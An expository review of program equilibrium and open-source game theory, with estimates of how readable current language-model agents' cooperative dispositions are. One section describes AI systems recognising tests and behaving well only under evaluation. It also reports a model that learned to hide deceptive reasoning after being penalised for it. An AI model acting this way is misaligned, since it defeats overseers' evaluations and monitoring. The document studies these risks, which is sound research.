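In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and then chooses an act. This is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, a point *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) takes from the mathematician John von Neumann.

Tennenholtz's example is a program that helps if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise refuses. If both firms in the running example submit it, they earn 2 each. If one firm submits anything else, the other's program refuses to help, so the first earns at most 0. Neither firm gains by switching, so mutual help is a Nash equilibrium even in a single encounter without reputation effects. Oesterheld (2022) recounts in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard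 had each described the same program in the 1980s.

Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that readable programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least the payoff it could secure if the others tried to minimize it. In the running example an agent can always secure 0 by refusing, so mutual help qualifies, but so do very unequal arrangements. Suppose one firm's agent always helps and the other's helps one time in three. The first firm earns 3 × 1/3 − 1 = 0 and the second earns 3 − 1/3, or about 2.67. Readable programs also don't guarantee cooperation. Mutual refusal remains an equilibrium, because a firm gains nothing by submitting a cleverer program against one that ignores its input and refuses.

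In the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld called program games a fairly literal model of how organisations might deploy AI systems. For example, a charity could publish the code that decides its donations, and other donors' systems could respond to it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the programs could also be prompts that language models interpret.

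### Matching copies in a mixed population

A program that helps only exact copies of itself has p = 1 and q = 0, so it can spread among defectors however small its initial share. But this holds only if all the conditional cooperators have identical program text. Oesterheld told Filan that an extra space, or the same rule written in a different order, would break the match.

If the conditional cooperators use ten equally common versions of the program, each version helps only one conditional cooperator in ten, so p falls to 0.1. The threshold share stays at zero because q is still zero, but even if defectors disappeared, every agent would earn 0.2 per meeting instead of 2.

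Copy matching also penalises improvements. In a population of such programs, a version with share s earns an average of 2s per meeting. If a developer fixed a security flaw in 5% of the agents, the repaired agents would average 0.1 per meeting and the others 1.9, so the repaired version would die out under replicator dynamics.

A looser check can again let defectors pass as cooperators. If agents compared only their underlying models and ignored their owners' instructions, a defector running the same model would pass. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament between programs that could read each other's code, in which many entries searched the other program for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

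### Proving that the partner will help

Danielson's programs tested a partner's response instead of comparing texts. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) does this with mathematical proof. In the simplest version, a program searches for a proof that its partner will help it, then helps if it finds one and refuses otherwise. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so the program never helps a partner that refuses it, and q is zero.

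It's less obvious that p is one. When two copies meet, each will help only if it first proves that the other will help, which looks circular. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this. If a proof system can prove the statement "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. Let P be "this program helps its copy":

1. If P has a proof, the program's search finds it and the program helps, so P is true.
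2. Step 1 follows from the program's code, so the proof system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P.
4. The search finds that proof, and the program helps.

A real program can't search forever, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works if the program considers only proofs up to a large enough maximum length.

This program also helps unconditional cooperators, which lets them become more common by drift. Barasz and colleagues designed a stricter program that helps a partner only if it can also prove that the partner would refuse to help a constant defector. Like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, it takes help from unconditional cooperators without returning it.

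In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) mainly warn that small changes to such programs can have surprising effects. For example, a more trusting program might help unless it finds a proof that its partner will refuse. Two copies of this program nevertheless refuse to help each other, because the four steps above work equally well when P is "this program refuses its copy".

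The trusting program also loses to the cautious one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a symmetry argument. Swapping "help" and "refuse" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore do opposite things when they meet. The cautious program never helps a partner that refuses, so it refuses and the trusting program helps.

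The main practical problem, as Cooper and colleagues point out, is that if the partner is a large neural network, proving anything about what it will do may be difficult or impossible.

### Running the partner's program

An agent can simulate another agent's program without understanding it. But if each program first simulates the other, the simulations never end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids this. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating its partner. Otherwise, it simulates its partner's response to it and copies that response.

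When two such programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At every level there is a chance ε that the program simply helps. The chain therefore ends sooner or later, and it always ends in help, which each level copies back to the one above. That makes p = 1. A defector refuses in the simulation, so it receives help only when the program skips the simulation, and q = ε. The general formula then gives

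x* = εc / ((b − c)(1 − ε)),

which is ε/(2(1 − ε)) in the running example. With ε = 0.05, the threshold is about 2.6%.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, and the formula for its threshold is the same as tit-for-tat's, with ε in place of 1 − w. An ε of 0.05 gives the same threshold as meetings that average 20 rounds, even though the agents interact only once. The threshold reaches 100% at ε = 2/3, which is also the highest ε at which Oesterheld's 2022 paper proves that mutual help is an equilibrium.

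A smaller ε lowers the threshold but lengthens the chain. The last column of the table assumes that an agent gives up 0.01 for each simulation it runs, including those nested inside others.

| ε | Simulations per agent when two such programs meet (average) | Threshold share, free simulation | Threshold share, 0.01 per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 51% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 17% | 17% |
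| 0.1 | 9 | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 2.6% | 3.5% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.005 | 199 | 0.25% | none |

In the bottom row, simulation uses up almost all of the payoff of 2 that an agent gains from mutual help, so defectors do better whatever the mix of agents.

The simulating program also cooperates with conditional cooperators of other designs. Oesterheld's 2022 paper shows that the simulating program and three proof-based programs all cooperate with one another. The stricter program of Barasz and colleagues joins in only if it tolerates a partner that helps constant defectors with probability ε. The copy-matching program cooperates with none of the four. In a population whose agents come from many developers, this compatibility matters more than a slightly lower threshold, because it keeps p high when the developers haven't agreed on a common program text.

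### Errors, fakes and groups

The results so far assume that every simulation is accurate. If each one instead gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, as might happen with a language model whose output varies from run to run, errors build up along the chain. With ε = 0.05, two simulating programs help each other in only 86% of cases, and they help defectors in 6%. The threshold rises only to 3.7%, but conditional cooperators now earn 1.72 from one another instead of 2. At ε = 0.01 the chains are longer, and two simulating programs help each other in only 67% of cases.

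A defector does more damage if it can tell a simulation from a real encounter. If it recognises half of all simulations and cooperates in them, q rises to 0.525 and the threshold to 55%. If it recognises more than about 65% of them, no share of conditional cooperators is enough. Oesterheld's program gives its copies no clue that they are being simulated, because a program deep in the chain receives the same input as one at the top. But a simulation of a language-model agent might lack the message history, live tools or network traffic of a real encounter.

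Groups create another problem because a program with two partners has to simulate both, and each of those simulations may start two more. Cooper and colleagues calculate that each simulation leads to 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the process is certain to end only if ε is at least one half. Simulating one partner at random prevents this growth, but it may not show which partner to punish, since a partner that refuses to cooperate in the simulation may only be punishing someone else.

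They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which each program uses to work out how many levels of simulation remain. Programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives every player strictly more than it could secure for itself. Without shared random numbers, the programs can sustain fewer outcomes, but a comparable result still holds for games in which each player's act adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. The group version of the running example is such a game.

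### Checking before trusting

Oesterheld's program copies whatever its partner does in the simulation, but in the donation game a calculating agent would refuse to donate no matter what it saw there. Simulation helps a calculating agent only in games where its best action depends on what its partner will do.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to predict the other. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she does and the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Bob gains $100,000 and Alice loses $100,000. If she declines, neither gains or loses anything. Without simulation the robot would defect, so Alice declines.

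Now suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn exactly what it will do. If she always simulated, Bob would always send a cooperative robot, and she could then save the money by trusting it blindly. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, these payoffs lead Bob to send a defecting robot 2% of the time. Alice simulates 80% of the time and otherwise lends without looking. On average, she gains $17,600 and he gains $20,000. As in Frank's model, a few defections have to remain.

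This result depends on Alice predicting the robot's actual choice. Kovařík and colleagues show that it fails if she can learn only the robot's probabilities because she can't access its random numbers. Bob can then send a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice will still lend to it after simulating. He can keep lowering the rate to just over 83%, where lending barely breaks even. At that point she can't recover the $2,000, so she stops simulating and declines to lend. A population of conditional cooperators has the same weakness when its members overlook partners that refuse only occasionally.

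Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also trust Bob partially, by lending through an arrangement that is less profitable but limits theft. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice does better by switching to partial trust, which reduces Bob's earnings. Bob therefore mostly keeps the rate at about 88%. An AI agent's owner could also make it easier to trust by letting partners see or set its random numbers.

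### Knowing a partner only partly

Full access to a partner's program is a demanding requirement, and agents may know only how similar a partner is to them. Oesterheld and other colleagues studied this case in 2023. According to Duclaux and colleagues, each program in these games receives a single number for how similar the two programs are and uses it to set its probability of helping.

It matters whether the similarity number is based on the agents' code or on their behaviour. If it is based on code, a defector made by changing one line of a conditional cooperator will score as more similar to the original than a genuine cooperator that another firm wrote from scratch. To compare behaviour, someone has to choose the situations in which to compare it.

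Duclaux and colleagues simulated partial access with the payoffs of the running example. Their population contained eight programs, including constant defectors, unconditional cooperators and the cautious proof-based program. Each agent received a signal that removed a fraction t of its uncertainty about which program it faced. The agent helped if, given this signal, the probability that it faced a program it would knowingly help was at least α.

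Every simulated population ended in full cooperation when access was complete (t = 1). With α = 0.8 and a signal that compared behaviour, every population ended in mutual refusal at t = 0.47 and in full cooperation at t = 0.48. Agents that demanded certainty needed complete access, but less cautious agents needed less. With α = 0.5, the critical level of access was 0.14 for the behaviour signal and 0.07 for a signal that compared program texts.

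The exact levels depend on the eight programs. The populations started from random mixes, so the simulations don't show whether a small minority of conditional cooperators could have spread. But cooperation appeared suddenly as access improved, similar to the two-type model, where conditional cooperators gain nothing from better reading until p/q passes 1.5.

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) finds a sharp threshold for agents that adjust continuously, as neural networks do in training. Each player has a set of numbers, and its behaviour depends on both players' numbers. Selfish learning switches from defection towards cooperation once each player's behaviour depends strongly enough on the other's numbers. A simple version of the running example suggests why. Suppose that raising an agent's own rate of helping by one percentage point raises its partner's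 rate by κ points, because the partner reads the agent's numbers. The agent gives up 1 and gains 3κ for each extra act of help, so it learns to help if κ exceeds 1/3, which is c/b, the same condition as for assortment.

### Disclosing private information conditionally

An agent may want to know a partner's circumstances as well as its program. Suppose that receiving help raises an agent's payoff by 3, and that giving help lowers it by 1 when the agent's server is idle and by 5 when it is busy. If both states are equally likely, agents that always help gain nothing on average, because they gain 3 and lose 3. If they help only when idle, each averages 1. But an agent that always claims to be busy, and so never helps, averages 1.5 with partners that believe it.

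If agents could show one another their actual server load, a partner could tell an honest refusal from an excuse. But a firm might not want to show its load, because that would reveal how much business it has. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton (2023) proposed that an agent disclose such information only if the other agent's program commits to disclosing its own. They proved that, under certain conditions, agents that can disclose conditionally can reach outcomes as efficient as if no information had been private, without a mediator. In the server example, this works only if the agents can't falsify their load figures.

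### Language models that write and read programs

For a long time, people wrote the programs in these games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests whether language models can read and write such programs. The models first had to read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates.

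The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced by a random string. All the models were less accurate on strategies that use randomness. If errors were equally common in both directions, the threshold in the running example would be about 8% at the higher accuracy and 12% at the lower. But tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation count as the same answer in this test, so it shows whether a model can detect programs that exploit cooperators, not whether it can recognise a conditional cooperator.

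Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent got one of three instructions. Payoff maximisers tried only to score highly, cooperative maximisers had to avoid deceiving or exploiting others, and deceptive maximisers could mislead others through their code. The agents in each pair wrote new programs ten times, after seeing the other's last program and the results so far. The programs could also read each other's code while they ran.

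The agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. Taking any coin earns 1 point, but taking one of the other player's colour also lowers that player's score by 2.

Every type generally scored best against cooperative maximisers. The other two types exploited them, but only moderately. Deceptive maximisers attempted exploitation most often and were the only type to use feints much, but they didn't clearly outscore their opponents.

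Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average scores into replicator dynamics, starting with a third of the population in each type. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from this and every other starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative maximisers and a population of deceptive maximisers were each stable, so the result depends on the starting mix.

These results are weaker evidence about the effect of readable programs than they might seem. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first of the ten attempts and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved to simple variants of tit-for-tat, which react to past moves and don't need to read the opponent's code. Repetition alone might have produced much of the cooperation. The types are also instructions, not strategies, so an agent permitted to deceive may still have cooperated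 most of the time.

### Whether the program shown is the program that runs

If a firm shares its agent's neural network, its partner gets billions of numbers it can't interpret. The partner can more easily run the network, but this shows only how the agent behaves in the situations the partner tries. The firm may also give the agent different instructions in the actual deal.

The partner must also know that the firm will run the program it showed. Suppose a defector shows the code of a conditional cooperator but runs a different program, and others notice the swap with probability v. The threshold is then the same as for a record that partners know with probability v, so in the running example conditional cooperators need to notice more than a third of such swaps.

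Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that deterministic programs can sustain only the equilibria of the original game if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its partner but does something else. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual refusal. The partner's response can depend only on what it sees, so a player that secretly switches from helping to refusing still receives help and earns more.

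In Tennenholtz's set-up, one shared computer runs both programs, so neither player can show one program and run another. He adds that this computer need not be able to carry out the programs' decisions. If it can't, a player could withhold help that its program had committed to.

Being readable can also make an agent easier to exploit. A partner with a working copy could privately try thousands of messages until it found one that made the agent help without getting anything in return. A calculating agent is at risk even without such a flaw, because others can see what terms it would accept. Suppose an agent submits a program that helps with probability 0.4 if its partner is certain to help, and otherwise refuses. A calculating partner that can make itself certain to help earns 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 by accepting and 0 by declining, so it accepts, and the first agent earns 2.6.

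An agent can protect itself by visibly refusing unequal terms, so that nobody gains by offering them. The cautious proof-based program does this, because it helps only a partner that is certain to help it. But agents built by different firms may apply different standards of fairness when the payoffs are less symmetrical than in the running example. If each agent visibly refuses anything less than a fair share by its own standard, two agents disposed to cooperate can read each other's programs perfectly and still both refuse.

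## How well can the dispositions of current AI agents be read?

An agent that can't inspect its partner's program has to judge the partner from messages, a record or earlier moves. To measure p and q for a language model, an experimenter would pair it with conditional cooperators and defectors and count how often it helps each kind. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 report either how a model reacts to its partner's last move, the gap between the two rates, or just one of the rates, so they allow only rough estimates of the threshold.

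### Reactions to a partner's moves

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games, ten of which tested cooperation. Their opponents included fixed programs such as tit-for-tat and constant defection. The models saw the full history and knew how many rounds there would be, usually ten. Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 93% and 4.5%.

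These rates describe responses to a single act and leave out the first round, so they aren't p and q. But we can calculate p and q if we assume that a model keeps to these rates for ten rounds and that all the conditional cooperators are copies of it. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 both help in the first round. Each then helps with probability 0.93 in the second round, 0.86 in the third and 0.59 in the tenth, because when one copy fails to help, the other is likely to refuse in the next round. Averaging over the ten rounds gives p = 0.76. Against a defector, the model helps in the first round and in 4.5% of later ones, so q = 0.14. The table gives p and q for other models, calculated the same way, with thresholds for the running example.

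| Model | Helps in first round | Helps after being helped | Helps after being refused | Estimated p | Estimated q | Threshold share x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 93% | 4.5% | 0.76 | 0.14 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 78% | 2.8% | 0.39 | 0.11 | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 72% | 1.5% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 63% | 0.4% | 0.17 | 0.07 | 31% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | none |

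The first estimate is probably too pessimistic. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's frontier models cooperated in every round with a program that always cooperated. If two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 also cooperated with each other in every round, p would be 1 and the threshold about 8%. The figures are also imprecise because Affonso pooled all ten cooperation games, and most of the models in the table played each opponent only once per game.

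The thresholds are low only when interactions are repeated. Claude Opus 4.6 helped every partner in the first round, so in a single meeting with no other information, p and q would both be 1. It would then act like an unconditional cooperator, and no share of such agents would be enough.

### Judging a stranger by its record

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models in single meetings where the model saw its partner's reputation score and a short history that matched the score. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated with high-reputation partners 53 percentage points more often than with low-reputation ones. For the two ordinary instruction-tuned models, the gap was 37 points.

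Jung and colleagues report the gap but not the two rates behind it. The gap still puts an upper limit on the threshold. If p − q is 0.53, q can't exceed 0.47, so x* in the running example can't exceed 44%. With a gap of 0.37, the limit is 84%. These limits assume that a high score always belongs to a conditional cooperator and a low score to a defector. The experimenters made up the records, so the test shows how models use a record but not whether they can recognize a misleading one.

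*Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) reports that a model cooperated 72.8% of the time with partners that the experimenters had told to always defect, even after exchanging messages with them. If q is 0.728, the running example has no threshold, even if the model helps every cooperator.

The paper is mainly about speeding up multi-agent systems by reusing earlier computations, which can leak traces of one agent's private messages to another. With this leak, the model's cooperation with the defecting partner fell to 46.7%, which would put the threshold at at least 44%. But the model also cooperated less with partners told to always cooperate, so part of the effect of seeing more of a partner's private planning was a general drop in cooperation.

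### Working out what kind of partner it is

To read a disposition from behaviour, an agent has to turn observations into a belief about its partner, and that belief into an action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) attributes models' difficulties to failures in these steps. In one of its games, each round is marked red or blue, and the partner is one of two types. The first type chooses action B in 18% of red rounds and 50% of blue ones, while the second chooses it in 95% of red rounds and 20% of blue ones. The agent therefore has to consider the colour of the round as well as how often its partner chooses B. If both types are equally likely at the start, seeing B in a red round raises the probability of the second type to 84%, while seeing it in a blue round lowers that probability to 29%.

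Models seem better at using information about another player than at inferring it from that player's behaviour. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested them in games where one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. When the experimenters told a model what its simulated opponent believed, the model predicted and chose better. Making models state their own beliefs about the opponent or keep notes didn't consistently improve their predictions from past play.

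Models have been more successful at identifying reliable partners. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), a model saw the history of four peers and had to pick the one whose answers were most reliable. A random guess would be right 25% of the time. On one set of exam questions, most models were right more than 90% of the time. On a harder set, frontier models scored above 85%, and two small models scored between 40% and 52.5%. But a partner can answer questions reliably and still refuse to help, so these scores can't be used as p and q.

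Deliberate deception is harder to detect. *WOLF* (2025), which introduces a test based on the party game Werewolf, reviews earlier experiments in which models such as GPT-4 lied convincingly but rarely detected others' lies. Those models are now old, and later ones may do better.

An agent's own choices also affect how much it can learn about its partner. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) points out that an agent sees what its partner can do when it hands over a task, but not when it takes the task over itself. A wary agent may therefore never get evidence that its partner is trustworthy.

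There is less evidence on how well people read AI agents. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), nearly half of the participants expected their partner to cooperate and cooperated themselves, and about a quarter expected defection and defected. These participants may have been responding to their partner, or they may have been projecting their own intentions onto the partner, as participants seemed to do in the small-talk experiment of Manson and colleagues.

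In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2. When the players could chat throughout the game, people tended to cooperate unconditionally with the AI, although they reciprocated with human partners under the same rules. Someone who cooperates unconditionally isn't using what they know about their partner's disposition, even if that disposition is easy to read.

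### Is there a stable disposition to read?

Inconsistent decisions by a conditional cooperator raise the threshold just as misreading does. If the agent reads every partner correctly but an irrelevant detail of the prompt reverses its decision in a quarter of meetings, p is 0.75, q is 0.25 and the threshold in the running example is 25%.

Some models' behavior varies a great deal even when nothing relevant seems to have changed. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents decided how much to contribute to a shared pool. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents contributed something 96% of the time in the baseline experiment, but 55.5% of the time in a condition of another experiment for which the paper lists the same settings (identical models, no manager and no communication). For Grok 3, the two figures were 16% and 4.5%. Each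 condition had only five runs of 20 rounds, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the gap. Such differences would also mean that a partner that had seen only one run could have formed a very inaccurate impression.

A single sentence can also change how a model treats its partners. Jung and colleagues reminded models that the best move in one round might not produce the highest total over the whole game. The reasoning model Qwen3-8B already cooperated more often with generous partners than with exploitative ones, and the reminder widened that gap from 53 to 80 percentage points, even though the rules and payoffs stayed the same. The same sentence didn't help an instruction-tuned model, so its effect depends on the model.

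The form of communication can matter just as much. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) gave agents different personalities and different ways to exchange messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of one model with selfish personalities cooperated 2% of the time when they could use ordinary language, but 53% of the time with one of the numerical formats. GPT-4o did not show this reversal. Affonso also cites earlier work in which cooperation varied with language and cultural context. According to *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), telling a model that its partner is a copy of itself may increase cooperation in some cases and reduce it in others.

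An agent's behaviour can change while its disposition stays stable. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), all the models cooperated less on average when the payoffs were harsher. Seyedin and colleagues found that Grok 3 rarely contributed on its own but always did once a manager could punish it. A calculating agent would also respond to payoffs and punishment, and a partner that knew its rule could predict its behaviour. If an agent responds to wording that doesn't affect payoffs, the partner would need to know the exact prompt to predict its behaviour.

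Even a stable agent can appear to change. *Playing Against the Machine* inferred different strategies for the same model, GPT-5.2, in different versions of its experiment. The model was responding to its human partners, who behaved differently in each version. Similarly, an observer who sees an agent mostly among defectors might mistake its retaliation for a habit of defecting.

Model updates can also change an agent's disposition. Affonso found that the cooperation rate fell from 56% in Gemini 3 Pro to 36% in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rose from 23% in GPT-5.3 to 48% in GPT-5.4. A model family's reputation may therefore be a poor guide to its next version. Affonso also tested the models without instructions from an owner, and such instructions could change their behaviour again.

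### Testing separate properties

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that more prisoner's dilemma experiments with current models are unlikely to help. Simple games don't resemble real interactions and probably appear in the models' training data. Current agents react strongly to wording and aren't very strategic, so one that cooperates may just be failing to pursue its goal. That kind of cooperation could disappear as agents become more capable.

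The foundation proposes testing separate properties instead, including whether an agent judges others' trustworthiness well, behaves consistently, keeps commitments even to its own disadvantage, and can disguise its aims. Researchers would need to learn how each property affects interactions between agents and which agents have it. Testing each property in many situations would make it easier to distinguish a lasting tendency from the effect of one prompt.

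This approach suits measuring p and q, because both rates depend on the reader and on the partner. A low p could mean that the reader judges badly, that it judges well but doesn't act on its judgment, or that its partner behaves erratically. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the two rates from one game aren't enough to tell which applies. But someone still has to combine the separate results to predict how a particular pair of agents will behave. The foundation accepts that researchers might choose or define the properties wrongly, so it would keep whole-game simulations to check those predictions.

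### Does behaviour in tests carry over?

Two agents can behave alike for most of a test and still have different dispositions. In the ninth round of Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 56%. In the tenth round, when partners could no longer retaliate, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, or may not have applied the reasoning that leads to defection in the last round.

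A harder problem arises if an agent can tell it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses simple models to examine when tests remain informative. In its example, a company runs an AI system through 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is misaligned, meaning it will sometimes deliberately do harm.

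Suppose a misaligned system does harm at random in 1% of cases, both in tests and in real use. It would almost certainly fail at least one test, so after a perfect result the odds that the system is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000. If the system instead recognises every test, it can behave well in all of them, and a perfect result is no evidence of how it will behave later.

If a misaligned system can't distinguish tests from real use at all, it has to choose one rate of harm for both. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the system has a 37% chance of passing the tests and, if it passes, does harm about ten times in 10,000 uses. Realistic tests can therefore catch many misaligned systems and limit the harm done by those that pass.

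Tests may still catch a system that can only sometimes tell them from real use, depending on which of the two it can recognize. If it often recognizes tests, a case without obvious signs of testing is probably real. The system may then misbehave in such cases, and some of them will turn out to be tests. But if it sometimes recognizes real use, it can behave well until it is certain that a case is real, and further tests won't catch it.

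The same distinction matters if conditional cooperators in the running example always pass the tests and help every agent that passes. A defector that has a 90% chance of recognising each test, and refuses to help when it fails to recognise one, passes ten tests in a row 35% of the time, so q is 0.35 and the threshold is 27%. With 50 tests, the threshold falls below 1%. But a defector that helps whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested passes any number of tests. If it refuses only when it is certain that it isn't being tested, and this happens in one real meeting out of ten, it earns an average of 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 among cooperators, who earn 2 from one another.

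Kovařík and colleagues present these models as illustrations, but the behaviour they describe has begun to appear. In one example they give, Claude 3.7 noted during a test that it was probably being tested, then decided not to give deliberately wrong answers. When they wrote, AI models' scores on tests of such awareness were well above zero but not particularly impressive, and Kovařík and colleagues expected the scores to rise. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites several other studies from 2025 in which AI models changed their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation. It considers simulated games especially vulnerable to this, because they look so unlike the settings where agents currently work.

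Models can also behave differently when they are told that nobody will keep a record. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, reasoning models cooperated about 12 percentage points more often when future partners would see their choice than when it was anonymous, compared with a difference of 4 points for instruction-tuned models. Seyedin and colleagues found that most models broke their word more often when punishment was anonymous, though GPT-4o's rate rose only from zero to 2.4%. If such differences persist in real use, estimates of p and q from public behaviour would be wrong for private dealings.

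A model's visible reasoning, the text it writes before answering, could show why it helped. In the Claude 3.7 example, this text showed that the model had recognised the test. But Kovařík and colleagues report that when OpenAI penalised one of its models for showing deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide the signs but kept the undesirable behaviour. Visible reasoning is therefore better evidence if developers haven't rewarded or penalised the model for what it writes there, though trading partners don't normally see this reasoning.

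### Identifiers, certificates and proof of the model

An agent identifier, such as the one on the cards that agents already exchange under the A2A protocol, lets partners attach a record to the right agent, though it doesn't reveal the agent's disposition. If the identifier stays the same after a model update, it could mislead partners, because the old record would describe a disposition the agent no longer has.

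A certified test result adds a record of behaviour that an independent tester has observed. It could help a stranger with no trading history, and *Beyond Successful Play* suggests that models make better use of information they are given than of information they must infer. The test result's value depends on whether the agent behaves the same way in real dealings. A certificate would also need to specify the exact model version and the owner's instructions. According to Affonso, no current deployment framework tracks whether a model's cooperative tendencies stay the same between versions, or guarantees that they do.

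One way to prove which model an agent is running is remote attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded. Cloud providers already offer this to customers who want to protect sensitive data. If the agent's partners also know how the model behaves in tests, they can infer something about the agent's disposition, but the owner's instructions may override the model's usual behaviour.

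For example, suppose half of all agents run on a model that cooperates conditionally and half on one that defects, and a fraction o of the owners in each half instruct their agents to do the opposite. For an agent that helps everyone running the first model, p is 1 − o and q is o. Conditional cooperators still make up half the population, but in the running example they earn more than defectors only if o is less than one third.

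Attestation could also cover the owner's instructions without revealing them to trading partners. An independent tester could examine the model, instructions and tools together in confidence, then certify a digital fingerprint of the whole package. Before each deal, the hardware would confirm that it was running the package with that fingerprint. Partners would then know that the tester had certified the agent they were dealing with, although it might still behave differently than it did in the tests.

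## What do populations of language-model agents do in experiments?

Certificates and test scores describe individual agents, so to learn how a whole population changes, researchers have many language-model agents play one another, copy those that earn the highest payoffs, and repeat the process. The models choose how to act, while the researchers choose the game, the starting mix of agents and the rule for copying. Few of these experiments were designed to measure a threshold share, but several of the papers include enough payoffs to calculate one.

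### Ten generations of donors

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran an early experiment of this kind. Twelve agents, all running the same model, started with 10 units each and played a donation game for 12 rounds. A donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient got twice that amount (b = 2c). No agent met the same partner twice, which ruled out tit-for-tat, but donors could see how a recipient had recently behaved. The six richest agents survived into the next generation, where they were joined by six new agents that wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. The experiment ran for ten generations.

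Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations, GPT-4o populations became less cooperative, and Gemini 1.5 Flash populations showed no reliable trend. The Claude agents developed increasingly complex ways of punishing free riders. Some of their strategies depended on how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved, which is the kind of information that simple standing and stern judging require. Only the Claude populations benefited from the option to pay to punish others.

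Runs of the same model also ended differently, depending on the strategies the first generation happened to write. A bistable population would behave this way, but so might any population of 12, because chance has a large effect in a group that small.

The survival rule penalized generosity more than replicator dynamics would. When a donor gives up 1 unit, a rival for the six places gains 2. This raises the average wealth of the other 11 agents by 0.18, so the donor falls behind that average by 1.18 instead of 1.

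It's also unclear how much selection contributed. New agents wrote strategies in every generation, and a model might drift towards generosity or suspicion through rewriting alone, regardless of which agents survived. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged this, and it adds a comparison population without selection. Its agents don't know the rules of their market, so they can't plan for selection as the donors could.

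### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned them into programs. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in Axelrod and Hamilton's example, and each match lasted 1,000 rounds. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. One prompt described the game directly, another hid it in a story such as a trade negotiation, and the third asked the model to criticise and rewrite its own first attempt.

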